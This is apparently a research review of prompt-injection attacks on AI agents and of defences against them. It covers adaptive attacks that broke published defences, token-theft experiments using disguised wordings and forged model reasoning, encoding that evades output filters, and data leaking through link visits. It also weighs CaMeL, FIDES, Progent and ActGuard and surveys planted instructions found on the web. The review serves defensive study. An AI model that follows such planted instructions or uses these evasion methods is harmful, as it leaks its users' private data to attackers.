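AI developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

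The coding result alone gives the misleading impression that Anthropic had solved the problem. An assistant that reads mail and web pages for its user may be closer to the graphical case, though neither test matches it exactly.

In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but was about as vulnerable as earlier models to malicious attacks on agents overall. According to a marketing agency's summary of the card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the newest card, which again include a section on prompt injection.

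A developer chooses the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts for its own card, so a rate from one company's card is weak evidence of how its model compares with another company's. The competition is better for comparing Claude, GPT and Gemini because it tested all three on the same scenarios.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the 12 with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

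The researchers automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better versions. They also held a contest for more than 500 human attackers.

Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. When an automated search generated the attacks instead, their success rate rose above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three *detectors*, separate programs that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against a fourth.

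Many of the texts that evaded the detectors looked like ordinary office instructions, as the email in EchoLeak did, so stricter detectors would also have blocked legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Another defence, MELON, runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text, and MELON flags it. A search for attacks that could defeat MELON succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it used full details of how MELON worked.

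These percentages measure something different from the competition's. A rate of 95% means that a search with many tries usually found a working attack, whereas the competition's 0.5% is the share of single tries that worked. The researchers also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in the tests on detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each try. An outsider attacking Copilot would get much less feedback. The experiment was meant to test whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

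Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans as a group succeeded in all of them.

### Stealing a secret from the context

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim tested data theft itself in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token, which its instructions allowed it to send to only one trusted server. The attacker controlled only the page. The token was fake, and the agent's tools recorded what it tried to do without carrying it out. A trial counted as a theft only if the agent leaked the token after reading a page with planted instructions but not after reading a clean one.

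GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted ten familiar kinds of attack that tried to make it leak a token, in all 200 trials. The researchers then tested eight new wordings. Seven presented the leak as a routine part of the task, and one was left undisguised for comparison. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of the trials with these eight wordings. Two wordings worked every time, and three, including the undisguised one, never worked.

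The other five models were all small or older. Rewording also made a large difference for four of them, but Mistral 7B leaked the token in about a quarter of trials with either wording.

The researchers then wrote five paraphrases of one successful wording. On GPT-4o, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random and tried each once would have had about a 96% chance of at least one success. That estimate is based on five texts and one model, and it assumes the attacker starts from an attack that already worked. When the researchers wrote 13 new pages from scratch, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials. Adapting a working attack seems much easier than inventing one, which fits the 63 near-copies in the Gray Swan competition.

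The table shows how several defences performed against the disguised requests. The GPT-4o and Llama rows come from different set-ups, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Defence | Trials with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction to keep the token confidential | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction listing specific ways not to leak it | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | The same list, plus a ban on sending it "in any form" | 0% |
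| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign training, with a separate channel | 32.5% |

The same GPT-4o test, done twice, gave results about eight percentage points apart, and most of the non-zero figures come from single runs. The table therefore can't show that a separate channel made the leaks worse, but it does show that neither the channel nor SecAlign came close to stopping them. Faulty installation doesn't explain SecAlign's results, because it blocked a standard attack in all 20 trials of a check, while the attack always succeeded against the undefended model.

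The broad ban worked, but Rahman and Kim do not recommend relying on it, since removing one phrase made the agent vulnerable again. They also used a second model as a detector, and it flagged all 80 planted pages and none of the clean ones. However, they had told it what to look for, and they did not test it against attackers trying to deceive it, like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A filter on outgoing text recognised the token in plain form and in several encodings, but always missed it in one encoding that its designers had not planned for. The only controls that stopped the leaks without having to recognise the attack were those that limited where the agent could send data or kept the token away from the part that read the page.

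The researchers also tried the disguised requests on ChatGPT, using their own account. It leaked nothing in 48 trials, so the true rate for these pages is probably below about 7%. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, or OpenAI's filters may have caught the pages. The test counted only leaks in ChatGPT's written reply and used no connected account, so it did not cover the routes that Radware used. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that attacks succeed as often against a product as against the bare model it is built on.

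### Why models obey

A model could resist planted text by recognising that it came from a web page, and so has no authority however it is worded, or by recognising that the request resembles attacks in its training. Ye and colleagues used probes to show that the style of a passage can override its label, and they argue that current models rely mostly on the second method.

Researchers gave OpenAI models access to a computer and asked them to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded no more than 2% of the time, except on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

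In a related test with harmful requests from the user, forged reasoning with absurd justifications worked about as often as forged reasoning with plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have followed the text because it resembled their own reasoning, whether or not it made sense.

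Planted text can also claim the user's authority. In the test where data leaks became more common as role confusion rose, the researchers used the same command throughout and varied only how the surrounding text introduced it. This is better evidence that role confusion causes leaks than comparing unrelated attacks would be.

Rahman and Kim report similar results. Instructing GPT-4o to protect the token made little difference, but the attacks failed when the planted page openly called the token a credential. The model apparently reacted more to suspicious vocabulary than to its instructions or the source of the text. If so, training on known attacks will keep lowering attack success rates on static tests, but attacks with new wording may still succeed.

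Ye and colleagues could run their probes on only four open models, with up to 120 billion parameters. Newer closed models may be better at telling sources apart. That could explain the low rates for recent Claude models, but so could training on many more kinds of attack.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability

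**1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%**

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the competition, the figure would be 39%.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends each wording once is certain to succeed. With the same average rate, the chance of success over 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the attacker varies the wording.

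The experiments suggest that wording does matter this much. When Gray Swan reran attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half of them worked on that model again, although the average attempt on Opus 4.5 had only a 1 in 200 chance of success. The system card for Opus 4.6 also contains evidence that the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would have grown to 78.6% within eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, reaching 78.6% took 200 attempts, presumably because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios while attacks succeeded quickly in others.

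Defenders can also respond between attempts. A company that receives a hundred strange emails may notice them and block the sender. A vendor that notices the pattern can update its filters for every customer at once. The 63% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who sends untested texts to a single target.

However, attackers can practise on their own accounts, where only the vendor could notice the failed attempts, and then send the victim just one email. Radware refined its ShadowLeak email on test accounts, and the final version worked every time in its tests. Practising on a self-hosted open model would hide the attempts from the vendor too, but it helps less against a strong target. In Gray Swan's set, none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every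 other model.

### What a consumer and enterprise test would vary

None of these experiments compares consumer assistants with enterprise ones. The competition's scenarios include online shopping, home automation, healthcare and finance, but Dziemian and colleagues group the results by type of agent, not by who controls the agent's settings. Rahman and Kim's agent held one secret, so their test could not measure how much more data could be stolen from an assistant that can search a whole company's files.

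A useful comparison would keep the model, the user's request and the planted text the same, and change one setting at a time:

- **Reach:** one personal mailbox, or mail plus shared company files.
- **Outside text:** whether the assistant may use mail from strangers.
- **Approval:** none, the user's approval before sending, or a block set by an administrator.
- **Outbound channels:** images, page fetching and file sharing, each on or off.
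- **Memory:** on or off, with a second conversation to test whether planted text survives.

For each attempt, the researchers would record whether the assistant retrieved the planted text, whether the model followed the instructions in it, whether any data leaked, and how many records that data contained. They would also need to run ordinary tasks without an attack, since otherwise an assistant that refuses to read mail would look safest.

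Such a test would need about 2,300 independent attempts under each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Because attempts with similar wordings tend to succeed or fail together, researchers would need many different attacks as well as many repetitions.

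## Experiments on limiting permissions and data flows

Some researchers assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and they test limits on what it can do when that happens. They count the attacks that still succeed and the legitimate tasks the agent can no longer finish.

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack). The agent handles a request such as paying a bill, while a file or message it reads contains planted instructions to do something else. Many of these instructions are meant to trigger a payment or another action rather than steal data, so blocking one doesn't always mean preventing a data theft. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaces the bill the agent needs, so the agent can't finish the task under any defence.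 The completion rates below therefore come from runs without an attack.

### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL, a design in which the model that decides what to do never sees text an attacker could have written. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, "quarantined" model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. It can only return values, such as a name or a date, for the program to use.

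Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her messages and send him her meeting notes. A planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no such step. But planted text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. To catch this, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and ordinary code checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

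Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which gave 144 pairs of a task and an attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use, so separating the two models was generally enough. In the other 47, the program already contained what the attacker needed. With the label checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of this kind succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks.

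The separation also failed unexpectedly when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, so the planted text could control the agent again until the researchers turned on the label checks.

An attacker can plant false data instead of an instruction, such as text that imitates the format of a genuine record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this on CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with the two models separated, and 23.1% with CaMeL's normal label checks. A strict version, which also tracks whether untrusted data influenced the steps the program took, reduced the rate to zero. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real products.

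Garby and colleagues also found a gap in the tracking. A program might change a public value only when a secret, such as an account balance, is below a threshold. If the balance is above it, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the value as secret, even though anyone who sees the value learns something about the balance. This would be hard for an outsider to exploit, because outsiders don't write the program, but it makes CaMeL's guarantee incomplete.

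Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences and found that CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of five models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, completion of Slack tasks fell from 95% to 24%, while completion of travel tasks stayed at 55%. The kind of task probably explains much of this difference. In most of AgentDojo's travel tasks, the request alone determines the steps, but in over 40% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read something before it can choose its next step.

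### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, allows the plan to change. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes how FIDES stores untrusted text in variables hidden from the planning model, which can open one if the task requires it. Everything the model does after that counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most sensitive actions.

The planning model can avoid this by sending a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. Ordinary code restricts the answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. The policy can therefore let the agent act on the answer.

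The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After removing cases the benchmark had scored wrongly, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
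|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks that simple label checks had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models should therefore complete more tasks under FIDES, but not all of them, because the policy is meant to block some, such as making whatever payment a file specifies.

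The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the planted text could be. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A company would have to identify its own untrusted data without that advance knowledge.

### A worked example: replying to an outside email

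Suppose Tom, who works for a mortgage lender, emails Priya in payroll to ask what her colleague Ben earns. Priya asks her assistant to handle the email. Only Priya and her manager may read the salary file. The table shows the labels on everything the assistant has read so far.

| Step | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads Tom's email | Untrusted | Priya and Tom |
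| The assistant reads the salary file | Untrusted | Priya |
| The assistant drafts a reply | Untrusted | Priya |

After the third step, Priya is the only person allowed to read both sources. The policy blocks the assistant's attempt to send the draft to Tom because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it and Tom is not a permitted reader.

If Tom's email had contained a hidden instruction to send him the whole salary file, the policy would have blocked that too, because the labels would have been the same as for an honest answer about Ben's pay. Priya therefore has to decide whether to approve the reply. If Tom had only asked when the payroll office opens, the assistant would not have needed the salary file, so Tom would still have been a permitted reader and the reply could have gone out without Priya's approval.

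Priya can also avoid the block by making a more specific request, such as "Send Ben's current salary to Tom at this address", because the assistant can then plan the task without reading Tom's email.

A planning system could still have a quarantined model write the message using Tom's email and the salary file. If the policy checked only the decision and the recipient, a planted instruction could make that model put every salary into the message to Tom. Giving the model only Ben's line of the file would prevent this.

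Labels can prevent leaks even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers a user's unread mail. One colleague has sent confidential sales figures, and another, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has asked about them. The labels stop the agent from sending an answer automatically. If the first colleague had copied the second on the original message, the agent could have replied.

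### Limiting each task to the tools it needs

A simpler approach is to give the agent only the tools that the current task requires. In the kernel experiment described earlier, Alhindi allowed each agent exactly the functions used in AgentDojo's own solution to the task. A company rarely has such a solution for each request, so a real system has to work out the permissions itself.

Progent (2025) derives a set of permitted tool calls from the user's request and can update that set during the task. DRIFT (2025) also plans the expected sequence of calls and uses a language model to look for instructions that conflict with the request. ROPE (2026) accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the detail back to the user.

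Ma and colleagues tested all three, and CaMeL, against an attacker that rewrote its planted text six times based only on which attempts had succeeded. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. The first two columns of figures cover AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The last covers AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from other people. CaMeL's AgentDyn figure comes from *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

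| Defence | Attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% | 47% |
| Progent | 8% | 63% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 6% | 49% | 18% |
| ROPE | 4% | 60% | 43% |
| CaMeL | Under 1% | 26% | 0% |

Progent appears to improve security on AgentDojo with little loss of useful work, but on AgentDyn it blocked most of the useful work. It's hard to predict at the start of a long task which tools the agent will need later. ROPE did much better on AgentDyn, but several of its developers also wrote the AutoDojo paper, so an independent test would be more convincing.

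Whether a defence is worth using also depends on the model. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the same attacker succeeded in 7 of 389 attempts with no defence and 6 of 389 with DRIFT, but DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed from 70% to 46%.

How much the user specifies in the request also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much they left to outside text. In the most open tasks, the user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. Only 24 cases were of the open kind, and the tasks differed in other ways, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

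With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT limited the agent to reading. That stops an attacker from changing anything, but also stops the agent from doing the items on the list.

### Checking each action before it runs

ActGuard, from September 2026, tries to avoid this problem by letting the agent change its plan. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools it may need next. If it then picks a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage responsible by removing passages one at a time and measuring how the model's preference for that tool changes. If it picks a predicted tool, ActGuard looks for the passage that supplied details such as an address or recipient. A second model judges whether the passage is malicious. If so, ActGuard hides it and the agent chooses again.

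On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 2%, and the agent completed 48% of its tasks, about the same as without a defence. With the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 5% to zero and the task completion rate fell from 70% to 60%. In the researchers' timing comparison, a task took about 106 seconds with ActGuard, 54 with no defence and 212 with CaMeL.

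Without the check on details, attacks on one group of tasks succeeded 24.5% of the time instead of 3.0%. As in Alhindi's payment attacks, the attacker often only needs to change the recipient in a tool call that the agent was going to make anyway.

ActGuard lacks the guarantees of the label systems because its final decision comes from a language model that an attacker may be able to fool. Wang and colleagues tried repeating the planted text many times and telling the second model to call it harmless, and neither worked. They did not run an automated search for new wordings, the method that defeated most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

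Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash also need an explanation, because their undefended agent completed only 5% of the AgentDyn tasks, while Ma and colleagues' completed 37%. When an agent completes so few tasks without a defence, adding any defence appears to reduce task completion less.

### Limits on retrieval and links

In the earlier example, filtering search results by the user's access rights keeps the salary file from reaching the salesperson. AgentDojo can't measure this benefit because each of its simulated accounts belongs to one user. A test would need at least two users with different access rights, and files that only one of them may read.

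Permission filtering did not stop the attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it checks only whether the person asking may read a file. A label system also checks whether the recipient of the answer may read that file, which would have mattered in both cases.

Link checks apply when the assistant opens a web address. Even with OpenAI's check for known public addresses, an attacker can publish a set of pages in advance and learn something from which one the assistant opens.

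With 1,000 such pages, each visit can convey one of 1,000 messages, or about 10 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so two visits are enough, one for the first three digits and one for the last three. But even with 1,296 pages, one for each pair of letters or digits, a 5,000-character email would take 2,500 visits. A limit on the number of visits would therefore protect long documents well but login codes poorly.

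Labels could close this gap too. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. If the assistant has read both a stranger's email and a private login code, both affect which page it opens. The policy would block the visit even though the address is public and contains no secret.

### Asking the user to approve

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user for approval instead of stopping. User approval is also the main safeguard in many products that have no labels. Each request takes the user's time and attention, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures how often different agents would have to ask.

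The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia on top of FIDES, as an agent that is given the policies in advance and takes them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every sensitive action needed about 48 approvals over all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could complete 24% of the tasks, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

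With the o4-mini model, FIDES needed roughly one approval for every two tasks it completed, and Prudentia one for every four. The difference was larger in a web browser, where an ordinary agent had to ask before each click or keystroke. It needed about three approvals to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated GitLab site. Prudentia needed none and blocked every attack, because the agent could do these tasks without reading anything other users had written.

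These figures measure how often an agent asks for approval, but not how well people respond, because the researchers assumed that the user would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. The researchers cite earlier work on confirmation fatigue, in which people stop reading security prompts, but did not test for it.

Anthropic's figure of about 93% approval among Claude Code users doesn't settle the question either. If 93% of the requests were legitimate, a careful reader and someone who clicks without looking could both approve 93%. The fall in attention that Anthropic observed is better evidence of fatigue. A direct test would mix malicious requests with ordinary ones and count how many people approved the malicious ones.

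Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. But if an attacker has planted an eleventh task and the user misses it, the agent will treat that as trusted too.

Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, whose plan could mark untrusted data as trusted without a person's approval. The attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did as the user asked, and only someone who knew what the file should have contained could have noticed the problem.

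### Which limits suit administrators and individuals

An organisation already has much of the information a label system needs, such as who may open each file and which email addresses belong to it. The organisation also needs someone to maintain the system. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing tools, but for each new connection a developer has to describe the tool's output, write code that assigns the labels and choose a policy.

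These systems are still mainly for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support to GitHub Copilot's command-line interface, but only for selected tools. GitHub's labels treat everything in a private code repository as trusted, so if an employee copied an outsider's bug report into one, any text planted in the report would count as trusted.

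Strict limits are easiest to use for repetitive work, such as processing invoices, where administrators know the steps in advance. The AgentDyn results suggest that the same limits would block much of what employees want from a general assistant. Even a good check on each action can miss a leak spread over many actions. For example, a policy might correctly allow an agent to look up any single customer record, which would let it copy the whole database one record at a time. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems.

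Maria can't write policies for her mailbox, but a vendor could work out many of the labels for her. The FIDES paper notes that the sender and recipients of an email are a reasonable first list of its permitted readers. An assistant that used this rule could reply to people already on an email without asking Maria, but ask her before sending the email's contents to anyone new. She would see fewer approval requests, each of them useful.

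With today's products, a user can give exact instructions that name the action and the recipient, and can require approval for sending but not for reading. Exact instructions help less with an agent like Dots, which looks for work without being asked.

Some people run an always-on agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer and have to choose its protections themselves. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents with 406 attacks, using planted fake passwords and checking nine channels for leaks. The attacks included malicious add-ons as well as planted text, so the rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's.

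With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, a version with more protections. Part of the improvement came from removing features, including the ability to load certain plugins. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every version, so switching to SeClaw made almost no difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse than OpenClaw on indirect prompt injection and one other of the four kinds of attack. Someone choosing a safer version of an agent would therefore need to know how it performs with the model they plan to use.

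## Field evidence on exposed data and real attacks

In an experiment, researchers decide how much data the agent can reach and plant the attack themselves. Field evidence covers how much data real assistants can open and what real attackers have tried. The two should be assessed separately, because an assistant may be able to open millions of files that nobody ever tries to steal.

### How much company assistants can reach

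Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) uses data from the first half of 2025 on a selection of the company's customers in several industries. Concentric AI sells software for protecting sensitive data, so it has an interest in finding widespread exposure. The report states that Microsoft Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation on average, and that employees had more than 3,000 interactions with the assistant.

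Taken literally, those averages mean about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than an ordinary question about a meeting or a budget would need. A "record" may be as small as a spreadsheet row, or the count may include records that Copilot could have opened but did not. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) uses "has access to" in its headline and "accessed" in its text. The difference matters because an attacker who plants an instruction can most easily steal what Copilot has already retrieved, and the number of records it could open is only an upper limit on the loss.

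The same customers had, on average, more than two million sensitive records shared without restrictions and more than 400,000 shared with personal accounts. Some of this exposure doesn't depend on AI, because an outsider with a working link to a file can open it without tricking an assistant into sending it.

*Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*, from CPABC, the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, reports that an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders were open to every employee. It also reports that only 10% of companies had properly labelled and protected their files against misuse by AI. Several of Microsoft's limits on Copilot depend on labels, so if that figure is right, most companies could not have relied on those limits.

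Oversharing also makes a particular file easier to steal, which these totals don't show. Suppose only five payroll employees can open the salary file. To steal it, an outsider has to get one of those five people's assistants to read a planted email. If someone accidentally shares the file with all 10,000 employees, the attacker can target any employee's assistant and doesn't need to know who works in payroll.

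### Companies that delayed Copilot

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (July 2026) reports a survey of 279 decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the US. Two-thirds said their organisation had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. In the same announcement, CoreView promotes its own product for repairing SharePoint permissions and does not explain how it recruited the respondents. A random sample of 279 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the error could be much larger if the survey attracted people already worried about permissions.

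CoreView also says that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI was already revealing sensitive information inside their organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026) instead reports that 73% of the companies delaying deployment gave this concern as their reason. Either way, the figure measures concern rather than how often Copilot had revealed sensitive information.

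The answers about everyday practice are more useful because respondents could observe it first-hand. Of the respondents, 63% said their organisations postponed or limited reviews of who had access to what because they took too long, and 46% had trouble getting employees to complete them. Among organisations that rated their own Microsoft 365 security as "established" or "advanced", 54% lacked at least one basic control, such as a second login step for administrators.

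Gartner, an analyst firm that sells research and advice, had found similar caution two years earlier. In its *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), 60% of respondents were running pilots, but only 6% had finished one and were moving to large-scale use. Gartner's *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports that security took more effort than organisations had expected. According to techpartner.news' *Gartner*, many respondents cited problems such as oversharing and the uncontrolled spread of files. Gartner's findings make it less likely that the vendors invented the problem, though its surveys predate several of the controls Microsoft now offers.

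Companies may also delay deploying an assistant because of permissions problems alone. For example, an employee who asks Copilot about pay might receive a colleague's salary from an overshared file, even though no outside attacker has planted malicious instructions.

All these figures concern organisations. On a personal account, the consent screen shows what an assistant may open, such as Maria's whole mailbox, but not how many people have agreed or how much their mailboxes contain. Vendors could count both from their own records. A good measurement would also compare the access people have granted with the access they use.

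### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common planted instructions are on public web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers separated the genuine instructions from the examples.

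They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (server names) in the sample, because some site owners had put the same text on hundreds of pages. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

Only 13 of those were aimed at getting data: nine requested the assistant's system prompt and four requested secrets. The most common wording, with 3,504 copies, told an AI system to return random numbers. Many others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing a page's content, or to expose automated visitors by making them include a certain word in a reply. Site operators had planted about 78% of the instructions on their own pages, so the typical author was a site operator annoyed by web scrapers.

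Another 598 instructions were traps for automated visitors, such as instructions telling an AI agent to contact an outside address. An agent that obeyed one would use an outbound channel, as in a data theft, but would not send any private data.

At these rates, an assistant that read 50 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once in seven years. The 13 instructions written to obtain data were on 10 pages, fewer than one in 100 million. If a company's 10,000 employees each had such an assistant, the company would encounter about four planted instructions a day, and one written to obtain data about every eight months. But people don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites overall, but higher rates in some categories of those sites, such as job listings and shopping.

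Three companies published searches of the web in spring 2026. Google also used Common Crawl, whose monthly collections hold two to three billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each passage, and had people check the results. It found a few attempts at data theft. The one example it published was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

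Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks (through its research group, Unit 42) and Forcepoint, used their own monitoring data. Sewani reports Forcepoint's findings in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Both companies sell protection against web pages that carry prompt injections, and both describe the attacks as "actively weaponized".

| Source | Where it looked | Planted instructions reported | Seeking data |
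|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 | 13 |
| Google | Common Crawl's monthly collections | No total given | "A small number" |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 13 described cases | 1 |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data, using four phrases | 10 described cases | 1 |

Unit 42 and Sewani describe examples, so we can't use their numbers to estimate how common such pages are. Their lists also overlap. Both include a website with instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal.

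### How capable the attempts were

Unit 42's one data-seeking case was a line in the footer of a personal website requesting a company's contact details. Unit 42 rates it "critical", but it rates attacks by what they request because it seldom has evidence of whether they worked. In Sewani's case, hidden text contained a request for an API key and an instruction to the AI not to reveal a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may have been a puzzle.

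The most elaborate page in these reports was designed to get a scam advertisement approved rather than steal data, presumably to make money. Unit 42 found that the page, which advertised military-style glasses, contained 24 instructions telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, hidden in many different ways. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working ad-checking system.

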